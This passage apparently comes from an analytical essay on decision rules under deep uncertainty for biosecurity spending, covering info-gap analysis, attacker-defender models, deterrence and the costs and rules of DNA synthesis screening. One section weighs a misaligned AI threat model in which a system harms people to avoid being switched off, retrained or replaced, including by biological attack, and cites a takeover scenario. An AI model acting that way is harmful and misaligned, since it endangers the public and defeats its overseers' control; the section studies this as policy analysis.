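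Ben-Gad and colleagues more usefully apply the method to a budget when both the probability of an attack and the damage are uncertain. In their example, a country divides its military spending between high-technology forces and large traditional ones. They assume that shifting money to high technology lowers the average damage from an attack but raises the chance of losing more than 60 per cent of national output. Using hypothetical figures, they find that wanting robustness changes both the size of the budget and how the country divides it. A biosecurity funder faces a similar choice if one programme reduces ordinary losses and another mainly prevents the worst ones.

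### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has spent years attacking info-gap analysis. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that it is a case of maximin. For each size of error h, the analyst checks whether an option's worst result within the uncertainty set U(h) is acceptable. Anyone can rewrite this as a maximin problem by giving each h a score of h if the option meets the requirement throughout U(h), and minus infinity if it fails anywhere in U(h).

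Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis is related to worst-case methods but distinct from them, because the possible error has no upper limit and so there is no overall worst case to find. Both men have a point. The formula does contain a worst case for each size of error, but the planner has to specify an acceptable result rather than the largest possible error, which ordinary maximin requires. Whether that makes info-gap analysis a new theory matters for academic credit, but it wouldn't change which policy a government chose.

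Sniedovich's other objection could change the choice. Info-gap analysis works outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so it tests a plan only near the estimate. Engineers have used the same calculation, called the "radius of stability", since about 1960 to study small disturbances to a system they understand. Ben-Haim recommends info-gap analysis when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast, but Sniedovich considers it the wrong tool for those conditions.

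Info-gap analysis can favour the riskier plan if it allows the same percentage error in every estimate. Suppose planners estimate that each infected person will infect two others and that the public response will take 10 days. Plan A works for any disease, provided the response takes no more than 12 days. Plan B works if the response takes no more than 15 days and each person infects no more than three others. Plan A tolerates an error of 20 per cent and Plan B an error of 50 per cent, so info-gap analysis favours Plan B. But if the planners are fairly sure of the response time and have very little idea which disease an attacker might release, Plan A is much safer. The analyst could correct this by allowing larger errors in one estimate than in the other, but would then have to judge which errors are more likely.

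Estimates can be badly wrong in a real epidemic. Birch notes that in early March 2020 SAGE was assuming that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, while a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had put the figure between 4.7 and 6.6. A plan that could tolerate a 50 per cent error in SAGE's figure would have failed if the Los Alamos team was right.

Estimates of the chance of an attack are even more uncertain. The hypothetical $1 billion measure breaks even at an annual probability of 0.02 per cent. With a best estimate of 0.3 per cent, it looks very robust, because the true chance could be 93 per cent lower and the measure would still be worthwhile. But a quarter of the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey gave 0.005 per cent or less, well below the break-even point.

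Sniedovich's objection is weaker when only one quantity is uncertain and every plan does worse as that quantity rises. If one plan works with a response time of up to 15 days and another with up to 20, the second tolerates more error whether the best estimate is 5 days or 10. The estimate changes the robustness figures but not how the plans rank.

### Whether an acceptable result is enough

Both methods belong to a family of rules that philosophers call robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that stays good enough across many possibilities instead of searching for the best one. Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021) argue in *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic* that this approach suits economic policy in a pandemic, and that European governments and central banks partly followed it. This use suggests that the approach is practical, but it isn't evidence that the approach leads to good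 decisions.

In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raise two challenges to robust decision making as RAND practises it. One is that the rule may seem plausible only because people are quietly relying on probabilities. Saying that a plan works "in most futures" is persuasive if the futures are about equally likely, but deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out that judgement. The surveillance example has this weakness. With 3,000 slow responses among the 10,000 futures, the revised plan fails less often than the original. If the analysts had included only 300, with the same failure rates in each column, the revised plan would have failed in 866 futures and the original in 822. Ranking plans by counting failures therefore treats each response's share of the sample as if it were a probability.

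Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should settle for good enough, since a planner could care about robustness and still want the best available combination of robustness and results. If two plans both keep deaths below 10,000 in every future, but one always saves 5,000 more people, a planner should clearly choose it, but the bare satisficing rule doesn't require that choice.

Voting theory offers some support for the rule. Ministries with different beliefs and values could each approve every plan they find acceptable, and the government could adopt the plan with the most approvals. This is a sensible way to reach agreement, and Lempert and colleagues designed their method partly for people who can't agree on probabilities or values. But the voting argument gives a single funder less reason to ignore differences among the plans that pass.

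A pass-fail limit also treats all failures alike, which is more dangerous in biosecurity. If the limit is 10,000 deaths, an outbreak that kills 11,000 people and one that kills 100 million both count as failures. A small change in the limit can also change which policy is preferred. In Ben-Haim's example, a minister who will accept 700 deaths should choose the innovative policy and one who will accept 800 should choose the familiar one, although neither limit is obviously more reasonable. Planners can reduce both problems by repeating the analysis with several limits and reporting the size of the losses when a plan fails.

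### When no plan is acceptable everywhere

Birch argues that in a pandemic no policy will be acceptable in every scenario planners should take seriously. In early March 2020, SAGE advised against suppressing COVID-19 as strongly as possible because it expected a disastrous second wave once the restrictions ended. This result was robust across the models SAGE was using, but they left out "game-changers" such as a vaccine, an effective treatment or a lasting change in people's behaviour, any of which could make strict suppression a much better policy than the alternatives.

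Adding these possibilities to the models would not solve the problem, because some game-changers are harmful. A more dangerous variant could emerge, and a country that had suppressed the first wave might then wish that more of its people were already immune. Birch sees no principled reason to include only the good surprises, but no policy gives an acceptable result against all the surprises, good and bad, so somebody has to decide which ones the plan should withstand.

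He proposes that advisers who recommend a policy should tell ministers in which scenarios they would seriously regret following the advice. For example, advisers who recommended closing schools in 2020 should have mentioned that children would suffer for no benefit to public health if very many people had already had the disease without symptoms. They should also have explained why relying on that possibility would be an extraordinary bet. This is close to the wager that Lempert and colleagues describe at the end of their analysis. It also brings likelihood back in, because calling the bet extraordinary means that so many symptomless infections were very improbable.

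A biosecurity funder might find a plan that works acceptably against natural outbreaks and most attacks by individuals, but no affordable plan that works acceptably against a very capable misaligned AI. If every affordable plan fails in that scenario, a pass-or-fail test gives the funder no reason to prefer one to another there, even if one would leave many more survivors. The funder would have to compare the size of the losses under each plan, and then decide how much of the budget to spend on reducing a loss that would still be unacceptable.

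## When the attacker responds to the defence

In all the payoff tables so far, the funder's choice does not affect which scenario occurs. This is a fair assumption for natural outbreaks, since whether a new strain of influenza appears does not depend on how many laboratories a government has paid for. Viruses can evolve resistance to a widely used drug, but they don't look for the weakest defence before they spread. People, governments and AI systems might, so buying a defence may also change which attack comes, or whether one comes at all.

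### When dominance reasoning fails

Manski begins by discarding dominated options, which never do better than some other option and sometimes do worse. This step can lead to a very bad decision when the choice affects which scenario occurs, even though it seems safe because it needs no probabilities.

Suppose a conspicuous defence costs $1 billion and deters many attackers but does not limit the damage from an attack. The invented figures are losses in billions of dollars.

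| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 100 |
| Defence | 1 | 101 |

Having no defence is $1 billion better in both columns, so it dominates. Minimax regret also selects it, because its regret is zero in both scenarios. But if the defence cuts the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls from $10 billion to $3 billion, so the dominated option is much better.

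Dominance reasoning is valid only if the government's choice does not change which scenario occurs or how likely each one is. Comparing the two rows within each column is a mistake here because the government may end up in a different column depending on what it chooses.

An analyst can fix the table by having each column describe how the attacker would respond to each of the government's options, since the government's choice doesn't change this set of responses.

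| | Never attacks | Attacks only if there is no defence | Attacks either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Defence | 1 | 1 | 101 |

The largest regret is now $99 billion without the defence and $1 billion with it, so minimax regret selects the defence. The regrets changed only because the columns are described differently.

The repaired table still depends on the analyst listing the right attacker responses. A rival government might think a large defensive programme is cover for an offensive one and attack in response. If the analyst adds a column for an attacker who strikes only if there is a defence, the defence has a regret of $101 billion in that column, and no defence is again the best choice under the rule. This happens however unlikely the new scenario is, as with other extreme scenarios.

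### Displacement

Defences can also move an attack instead of stopping it, which criminologists call displacement. Suppose an attacker has two routes to harm. The first succeeds with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.3, and a defence cuts the first to 0.1. The defence lowers the chance of a successful attack by 0.3 if the attacker stays with the first route, but by only 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.3, if the attacker switches to the second.

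The break-even probability triples if the attacker switches in response to the defence. If a successful attack would cost $1 trillion and the defence costs $1 billion a year, the defence is worth buying against a fixed attacker when the annual chance of an attempt is above 0.33 per cent, and against one who switches when it is above 1 per cent. If only a share s of attackers would switch, the defence lowers an attempt's chance of success by an average of 0.3 − 0.2s.

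Assessing defences one at a time is also misleading when the attacker can switch routes. Suppose a second defence would cut his chance of success on the second route to 0.1. On its own it achieves nothing, because he was going to use the first route anyway. The two defences together reduce his chance from 0.4 to 0.1, a gain of 0.3, but separate assessments would credit the first with a gain of 0.1 and the second with none.

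An attacker can't avoid a measure that works on every route by switching routes. A measure that reduced the chance of success by a quarter on both routes would lower the attacker's best chance from 0.4 to 0.3, as much as the narrow defence that cut one route by three quarters. If the attacker couldn't switch away from that route, the narrow defence would lower the chance of success by three times as much as the broad one.

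How easily attackers can switch approaches probably depends on who they are. Skills, equipment and contacts that suit one approach are often little use for another, so an individual with patchy training may be capable of only one. A state can pay for several teams and drop the approaches its rivals have blocked. Displacement is therefore a stronger reason to distrust estimates of a narrow defence's effectiveness when the attacker is a state than when the attacker is an amateur.

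### Deterrence

If success looks unlikely enough, some attackers never start. Let q be the chance of success on the attacker's best route, V the value he places on success and K the cost of trying, including the risk of punishment. If failure brings him nothing, he goes ahead when

qV > K

or, dividing by V, when q is above K/V. Governments can put him off by raising K, which is deterrence by punishment, or by lowering q, which is deterrence by denial.

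The same defence can therefore be worth more or less than against an attacker who does not adapt. The table uses the same two routes as before, with an attacker who knows his chances.

| Attacker | Chance of a successful attack without the defence | With the defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the first route | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Switches, and would try at any odds | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
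| Switches, but gives up if his best chance is below 0.35 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last two attackers differ only in how badly they want to succeed, but the defence is worth four times as much against one as against the other. A sect that hopes to end the world and does not fear death might try at almost any odds. A lone attacker who doesn't fear punishment might still decide not to try if the chance of failure is high.

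In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) build a national strategy around this effect. They argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are spreading abilities that once belonged to state programmes, and that deterrence by denial and by punishment are "increasingly insufficient". They propose instead to make adversaries less confident that an attack would succeed, spread widely or bring a strategic advantage. Their strategy combines prevention and early detection with attribution (finding out who was responsible), a faster response and a stronger ability to recover.

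Much of this resilience is still denial in the formula's sense, because it lowers what an attacker can expect to achieve. Ordinary denial blocks the attack itself, while resilience is broader because it also reduces what the attacker gains from an attack that gets through. That should make displacement harder, since a resilient country recovers quickly whichever route the attacker chooses. This argument is most persuasive for a government that wants a military advantage, and much less so for someone who would be satisfied with a few dozen deaths and the resulting panic.

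This kind of deterrence depends on the attacker's beliefs, which may be wrong. He has to know about the defences and expect them to work. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated how well beginners with AI would do in the laboratory, and a would-be attacker could easily overestimate himself in the same way. Publicising the defences helps to deter him but may also show him where the gaps are.

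Deterrence is also very hard to measure, because a year without an attack looks the same whether the defences put attackers off or nobody was planning an attack. The case for a measure whose only benefit is deterrence therefore depends on a guess about what potential attackers are thinking. Funders can partly avoid this problem by buying measures whose benefits in natural outbreaks would nearly cover their cost. Several of the Belfer proposals, such as nationwide disease monitoring, might qualify.

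In their info-gap model of defence spending, Ben-Gad and colleagues use a best estimate in which the chance of attack falls as spending rises, but they allow for the whole relationship to be wrong. They also point out that an opponent's intentions can change. In the summer of 1941, Japanese leaders were still debating whether to attack the Soviet Union or the Western powers, so even a perfect account of their intentions in June might have misled a planner by December.

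### The 2008 criticism of the US risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security had to account for intelligent attackers when it ranked 28 biological agents by risk in its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. Experts estimated the probabilities of the decisions terrorists might make, and a computer model combined these with estimates of the consequences. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the method in 2008 and recommended against using it for decisions until the department had corrected the faults.

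Some of the faults were mathematical errors, but the more interesting criticism was about the experts' probabilities. The council accepted that analysts can represent natural disasters as random events. Terrorists, however, watch the defences and adjust their plans, so the probability that they choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The analyst should work out what the attacker would want to do given the defences, instead of asking experts for a fixed probability before the defences are known.

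The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the report's technical chapter, gives the example of scientists discovering that an agent was far more or less harmful than they had thought. The estimated consequences would change, but the estimated probability that terrorists would choose the agent would not. The department also reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total, so if better defences had cut the expected harm from every agent to a third, none of the published results would have changed. This is a serious defect in a tool meant to guide spending on defences.

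Five members of the committee made the case to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine applying the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to that choice of target and that choice of weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This analogy is weaker than the rest of their argument. Any one detailed plot should have a tiny probability, and a proper assessment adds up all the plots, so small numbers for each are no sign of a mistake. The method's real flaw is that it uses fixed probabilities, even though blocking one plot makes the others more likely.

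Defenders of the department's approach replied that every probability depends on what people know at the time, whether it concerns a terrorist or a nuclear reactor. That is true, but unlike a reactor, an attacker may know things about his own plans and opportunities that the experts don't, and he can act on what he learns about the defences. The council said that no alternative to probability theory was needed, but it objected to where the department had put the probabilities.

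DHS publicly welcomed the review and promised to adopt all its "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", wording that let it decide which ones qualified. Parnell, Borio and colleagues had already concluded that the changes in the 2008 edition did not address the criticism.

### Attacker-defender models

The committee proposed three replacements. One was a decision tree in which the attacker's moves are choices and only events such as detection are left to chance. Another was a game-theoretic model that repeatedly draws the payoffs at random to allow for uncertainty about consequences. The third was a three-step model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender responds with whatever the investment made available.

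Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, worked out the three-step version, in which the defender minimises the maximum damage the attacker can cause after the defender's best response. Their small example uses abstract attacks and arbitrary units. In the table below, the first three damage columns show the damage before any response, and the last shows the most damage the attacker can cause once the defender has responded.

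| Defence budget | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst | Worst after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7.3 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |

The first 2 units of budget do nothing about Attack 1, so before any response the attacker can still cause the full damage of 10. The response lowers this to 9, and all the benefit comes from it. An analyst who treated the three attacks as equally likely would think that the same 2 units had removed more than a quarter of the damage. Spending 3 units buys a different defence, which is less effective against Attack 2 but has some effect on all three attacks.

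This is the worst-case reasoning that Savage thought too pessimistic in Wald's theory. It is easier to justify here because an enemy, unlike nature, may try to choose the most harmful scenario. But few enemies are as capable as the one in this model, who sees every defence, knows how much damage each attack would do and wants only to maximise that damage. Brown and colleagues accept that their method overestimates what attackers can achieve. A government that planned entirely on this basis could overspend on defences against attacks that no real group has the skill to carry out.

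The example also leaves out deterrence. The attacker's probabilities must add up to one across the listed attacks, so he always attacks something. The model can therefore help divide a budget, but deciding how large the budget should be requires a separate estimate of whether anyone will attack.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) combines the two approaches. In its model, the attacker makes choices, but chance determines whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. The paper applies the model to a bioterrorism problem with made-up data, so the demonstration is evidence that the calculation is possible, but not that any particular defence is worth buying.

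A later method called adversarial risk analysis also drops the assumption that each side knows the other's aims. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The defender models the attacker's decision, allowing for uncertainty about what the attacker wants, and uses the model to calculate how likely each of the attacker's possible actions is.

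In the two-route example, suppose the defender knows only that the lowest chance of success a potential attacker would accept could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Without the defence, the best chance is 0.4, so 40 per cent of potential attackers try and 40 per cent of those succeed, which is 16 per cent of all potential attackers. With the defence, 30 per cent try and 30 per cent of those succeed, which is 9 per cent of the total. The defence therefore removes about 44 per cent of successful attacks. If it had displaced attackers without deterring any, it would have removed 25 per cent. The probability of an attempt is now an output, as the council wanted, but it depends on the assumption about what attackers will accept, and nobody has good data on that.

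### Would biosecurity protect against a misaligned AI?

For misaligned AI, the case for biosecurity is mostly a deterrence argument, and it has four premises.

1. A misaligned system would gain from weakening people's ability to resist it.
2. A biological attack is one means open to it.
3. Defences lower the chance that such an attack would succeed.
4. A lower chance of success prevents the attempt or delays it.

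The first premise is plausible because people can switch a system off, retrain it or build a rival. But a system that still depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips would harm itself by killing them. The premise is more plausible for a system that already has automated industry, or whose goal does not require it to survive.

The second premise is that the AI system could get the laboratory work done. People who worry about AI takeover often mention biology because disease would not threaten an AI system. But if the system could not get the work done, biosecurity would be protecting against an attack that would not happen.

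Defences that contain natural epidemics should have some effect on engineered ones too, which supports the third premise. The size of that effect is unclear, especially if the system planned around the defences.

The fourth premise is the most likely to fail, because it requires a system that weighs its chances and has something to gain by waiting. The rule qV > K still applies, with K now including the value of staying quiet, which the system gives up by making an attempt. A system that expected to become more powerful would have a good reason to wait for better odds, but one that expected its developers to replace it next month would lose little by trying at poor odds, like the attacker who does not expect to survive.

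Critics object that a sufficiently capable system would find another route, which is the extreme case of displacement. If the second route in the earlier example succeeded with probability 0.39 instead of 0.3, blocking the first would lower the attacker's chance of success by only 0.01. A very capable system might have dozens of routes, some unrelated to biology.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the kind of outcome these critics fear. In one of its two endings, a misaligned system wins the trust of governments, gains control of much of the economy and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that July that the scenario lets the leading AI become far more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that the same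 technical progress should also bring cleaner indoor air, faster detection and better treatment. His objection is fair, but it assumes that people build these defences in time and that the misaligned system does not control them.

The usual reply is that the objection holds for the most capable systems, but defences could still delay earlier or weaker ones. A system with only one workable route might give up or wait if that route closed, which would give people time to find and fix the problem with the system. If developers had, to use an invented figure, a 20 per cent chance of doing so each year, a three-year delay would give them about a 49 per cent chance. The delay would not have this benefit if nobody were looking for the problem.

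Delay may also be harmful. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI speeds up biology in general, so human attackers will become more dangerous even if AI systems refuse to help them. The essay disputes the idea that people should hurry to build superintelligent AI because it would protect them from engineered plagues. According to the essay, a short transition to such a system would leave less time for biological attacks, but also less time to make the system safe. A commenter replies that people could direct AI towards monitoring and other defensive work, which could "buy a lot of time".

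If the commenter is right, biosecurity could help against misaligned AI without deterring any AI system, because people who felt reasonably safe from engineered diseases would have less reason to rush to develop something more dangerous. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the fourth premise. But it assumes that governments and companies would slow down once one of their reasons for hurrying was gone, and they may have many other reasons to hurry.

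A planner can account for both sides by treating an early, limited system and a very capable one as separate scenarios. Suppose a $1 billion biosecurity programme would prevent $500 billion of harm from the limited system and none from the very capable one. If the only alternative is to spend nothing, buying the programme has a regret of $1 billion if the system is very capable, and refusing it has a regret of $499 billion if the system is limited. The objection then barely weakens the case for buying. It is much stronger if the same money could go to research or oversight that might stop a very capable system from being misaligned, because the regret from choosing biosecurity would then include the harm that this work could have prevented.

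## Does DNA synthesis screening qualify?

Synthesis screening can hinder only attackers who have to get synthetic DNA from someone else, and it does nothing about viruses that arise naturally. These limits make it an unlikely no-regret measure, but it is cheap enough that it can be worth funding even if it prevents only a little harm.

### From order to decision

When a customer places an order, the provider's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, someone at the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order. US health department guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that everyone involved keep records of who received any sequence of concern, which would help investigators trace it later.

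Checking the sequence costs very little, because free software can do it. Checking the customer is more expensive, since someone may have to go through publication histories, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210. If a company repeated the check for every order, the human reviewer would add between 7 and 20 per cent to the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

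The provider pays these costs first and also loses the revenue from any order it refuses. It may recover some of the money through higher prices, and its customers bear the delays. Most of the benefit goes to people who have never ordered DNA. Gammack, who heads a company that screens, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order. That is why many providers want government regulation.

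### The European cost-benefit analysis

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (March 2026) is the most detailed estimate of whether screening is worth its cost. It compares current practice, in which some providers screen voluntarily, with three policies the EU could adopt: issuing voluntary guidance, making screening a condition of its research funding, and requiring screening by law. The table gives average annual figures for 2027 to 2036, in millions of euros discounted to 2026. The columns don't add up exactly because RAND rounded its figures.

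| | Voluntary guidance | Condition of EU funding | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration and enforcement | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Researchers' compliance | 17 | 34 | 69 |
| Providers' screening | 8 | 37 | 270 |
| Research lost or delayed | 1 | 51 | 310 |
| **Total cost** | 38 | 140 | 660 |
| Harm avoided from accidents | 100 | 550 | 1,800 |
| Harm avoided from attacks | 75 | 370 | 2,300 |
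| **Total benefit** | 180 | 920 | 4,100 |
| **Net benefit** | 140 | 780 | 3,500 |
| 90 per cent range of net benefit | −40 to 720 | −70 to 3,250 | −400 to 14,000 |
| Share of attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |

The net benefit of a legal requirement averages €3.5 billion a year over ten years. RAND's summary gives this average as €4.6 billion, but that is the estimate for 2036, when the market for synthetic DNA will be larger.

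All three policies return roughly €5 to €7 for each euro spent, so the extra return from a stricter policy is a more useful basis for choosing between them than the ratio. Moving from a funding condition to a legal requirement costs another €520 million a year and brings another €3.2 billion in benefits. On these figures, a government that chose the funding condition for its slightly better ratio would give up most of the gain.

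RAND estimated the benefits for four kinds of event: pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza, smaller international outbreaks, disruptions to farming, and attacks or accidents that do not spread. For each one, it multiplied together the annual probability, the cost to the EU, the chance that the event would result from a DNA order placed in the EU, and the chance that the policy would stop it. The cost includes a monetary value for years of healthy life lost. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, RAND ran the calculation 1,000 times, drawing new values for more than 200 of them each time. The net benefit was negative in about 7 per cent of the runs, mostly those with a very low chance of a pandemic.

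Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics. RAND assumes a 1 per cent chance of a human-caused pandemic in 2027, which would cost the EU €12 trillion to €28 trillion. Using the middle of that range gives an expected loss of about €200 billion a year. The estimated benefit of a legal requirement in 2027 is €2.9 billion, so screening would remove at most 1.5 per cent of the expected loss. In the break-even formula, r is therefore about 0.015, much smaller than the half or the twentieth in the earlier examples. r is low because many outbreaks would not begin with a DNA order in the EU, and screening would stop only some of those that did. The policy still looks worthwhile because the possible loss is so large compared with the cost of screening.

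### How far to trust the estimate

RAND based its 1 per cent figure on the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5 per cent, the estimate that assumed AI could match top virologists on a written test. RAND calculates that a legal requirement would break even in 2036 if the 2027 probability were 0.06 per cent. It would therefore more than break even at the experts' initial 0.3 per cent, or at the 0.2 per cent that forecasters in the later survey gave after the laboratory trial. It would not break even at 0.005 per cent or less, which is where a quarter of those forecasters had earlier put the chance.

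The mismatch in severity is a bigger problem. The institute asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, but RAND treats the resulting figure as the chance of something roughly as bad as COVID-19, which killed many millions. An epidemic that barely met the institute's definition would do a small fraction of the harm RAND assumes.

RAND finds that the policy would also fail if the average pandemic cost the EU less than €1 trillion, but it tests each assumption separately. Two moderate errors together could have the same effect. A 0.06 per cent chance of a €20 trillion pandemic has the same expected cost as a 0.3 per cent chance of a €4 trillion one. If the initial expert forecast is right and the typical outbreak costs the EU €4 trillion, the policy only breaks even.

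RAND may, however, have overestimated costs. It assumes that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, although some companies report about $20, and it describes its cost estimates as conservative.

RAND says that Sentinel Bio commissioned the study. Sentinel Bio is a non-profit that funds work on screening and employs the people who wrote the Institute for Progress plan. RAND also says that its researchers initiated the study independently and that donors have no influence over the findings. The sponsorship is a reason to look carefully at assumptions that favour screening, such as the 1 per cent probability, though it does not show that the results are wrong.

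A British study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found benefits of £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, or a net gain of £150 million a year. RAND adapted the British model for its own study, so the two results are only partly independent. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite the British figure in *Competitive Compliance* and say they would expect broadly similar results in the United States. The three economic endorsements of screening therefore rest largely on one model.

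### The rules in force

In 2024 the American government introduced rules that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders, but it let companies attest to their own screening. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. The replacement, a national policy called NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

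According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. The 2024 rules had started with a threshold of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to them.

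The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

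Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals do not have to comply with NSTM-6, so it is closer to RAND's second option than to its third. RAND estimated that the second option would stop only 6 per cent of attacks. The American figure could be higher, because a supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. RAND's estimate is for a different market and different rules, so it suggests that partial coverage may stop few attacks but does not predict the figure for the United States.

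*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes specialists who welcome the policy but doubt parts of it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University points out that NIST has much to do in little time without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines and merely encourage manufacturers to replace or buy back old ones.

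Two bills in Congress would go further. S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. H.R. 10197 reached the House in August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027. California is considering its own requirement, but Gammack argues that differing state rules would be hard to administer.

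The European Commission has proposed a legal requirement for screening in its Biotech Act, and RAND's third option is meant to represent this proposal. Member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on the law. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024 and has named mandatory screening as a priority. New Zealand has introduced legislation.

One country's rules may also change what companies do elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a German company that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. RAND estimates that such effects could raise the benefits of an EU law by about half, but leaves them out of its main results.

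Political support for a legal requirement is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (3 June 2026) calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with the Nobel laureate David Baker. The letter calls this a rare agreement among people who often disagree. The AI companies' support is less surprising because the burden falls mainly on DNA providers rather than AI developers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes. Their support makes a law more likely to pass, but it isn't evidence that screening works.

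### Coverage and performance

The Institute for Progress plan sets four targets for 2030.

1. More than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
2. Attackers cannot easily tell which companies might fail to stop them.
3. Legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and without much trouble.
4. In realistic tests, 90 per cent of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences.

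The 80 per cent target comes partly from a model of how an attacker might respond to screening. In that model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent. According to the plan, there is nothing special about 80 per cent, and 75 per cent would already be much better than 30.

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, of which 25 per cent are in the United States, 11 per cent in the EU and 33 per cent in China. If only the United States and the EU required screening, their laws would cover 36 per cent of providers, well short of the level at which the model shows large benefits. Adding China would bring the total to 69 per cent. Chinese participation therefore matters a great deal, although voluntary screening by companies elsewhere would raise these figures, and they count companies rather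 than orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) add in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many providers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen.

The plan supports its case for partial coverage with the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one in the cities that introduced it, but car theft there fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's own model, in which low coverage does almost nothing. This kind of deterrence also depends on a fear of arrest, which some people who would use a biological weapon don't have.

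High coverage is of little use if the checks do not work. Tests of providers, most of them unpublished, have found gaps in compliance. A 2025 study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software could miss dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Developers have since updated the software. The Institute for Progress notes that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. It concludes that AI redesign is not yet the most urgent problem, but it expects AI to weaken this protection.

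By November, Sentinel Bio, which has campaigned for screening, was more cautious. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report that technical advances over the previous six months had forced them to change their strategy. They accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would give it a lower priority if that happened. This makes a ten-year estimate of screening's benefits harder to rely on.

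### Value in each scenario

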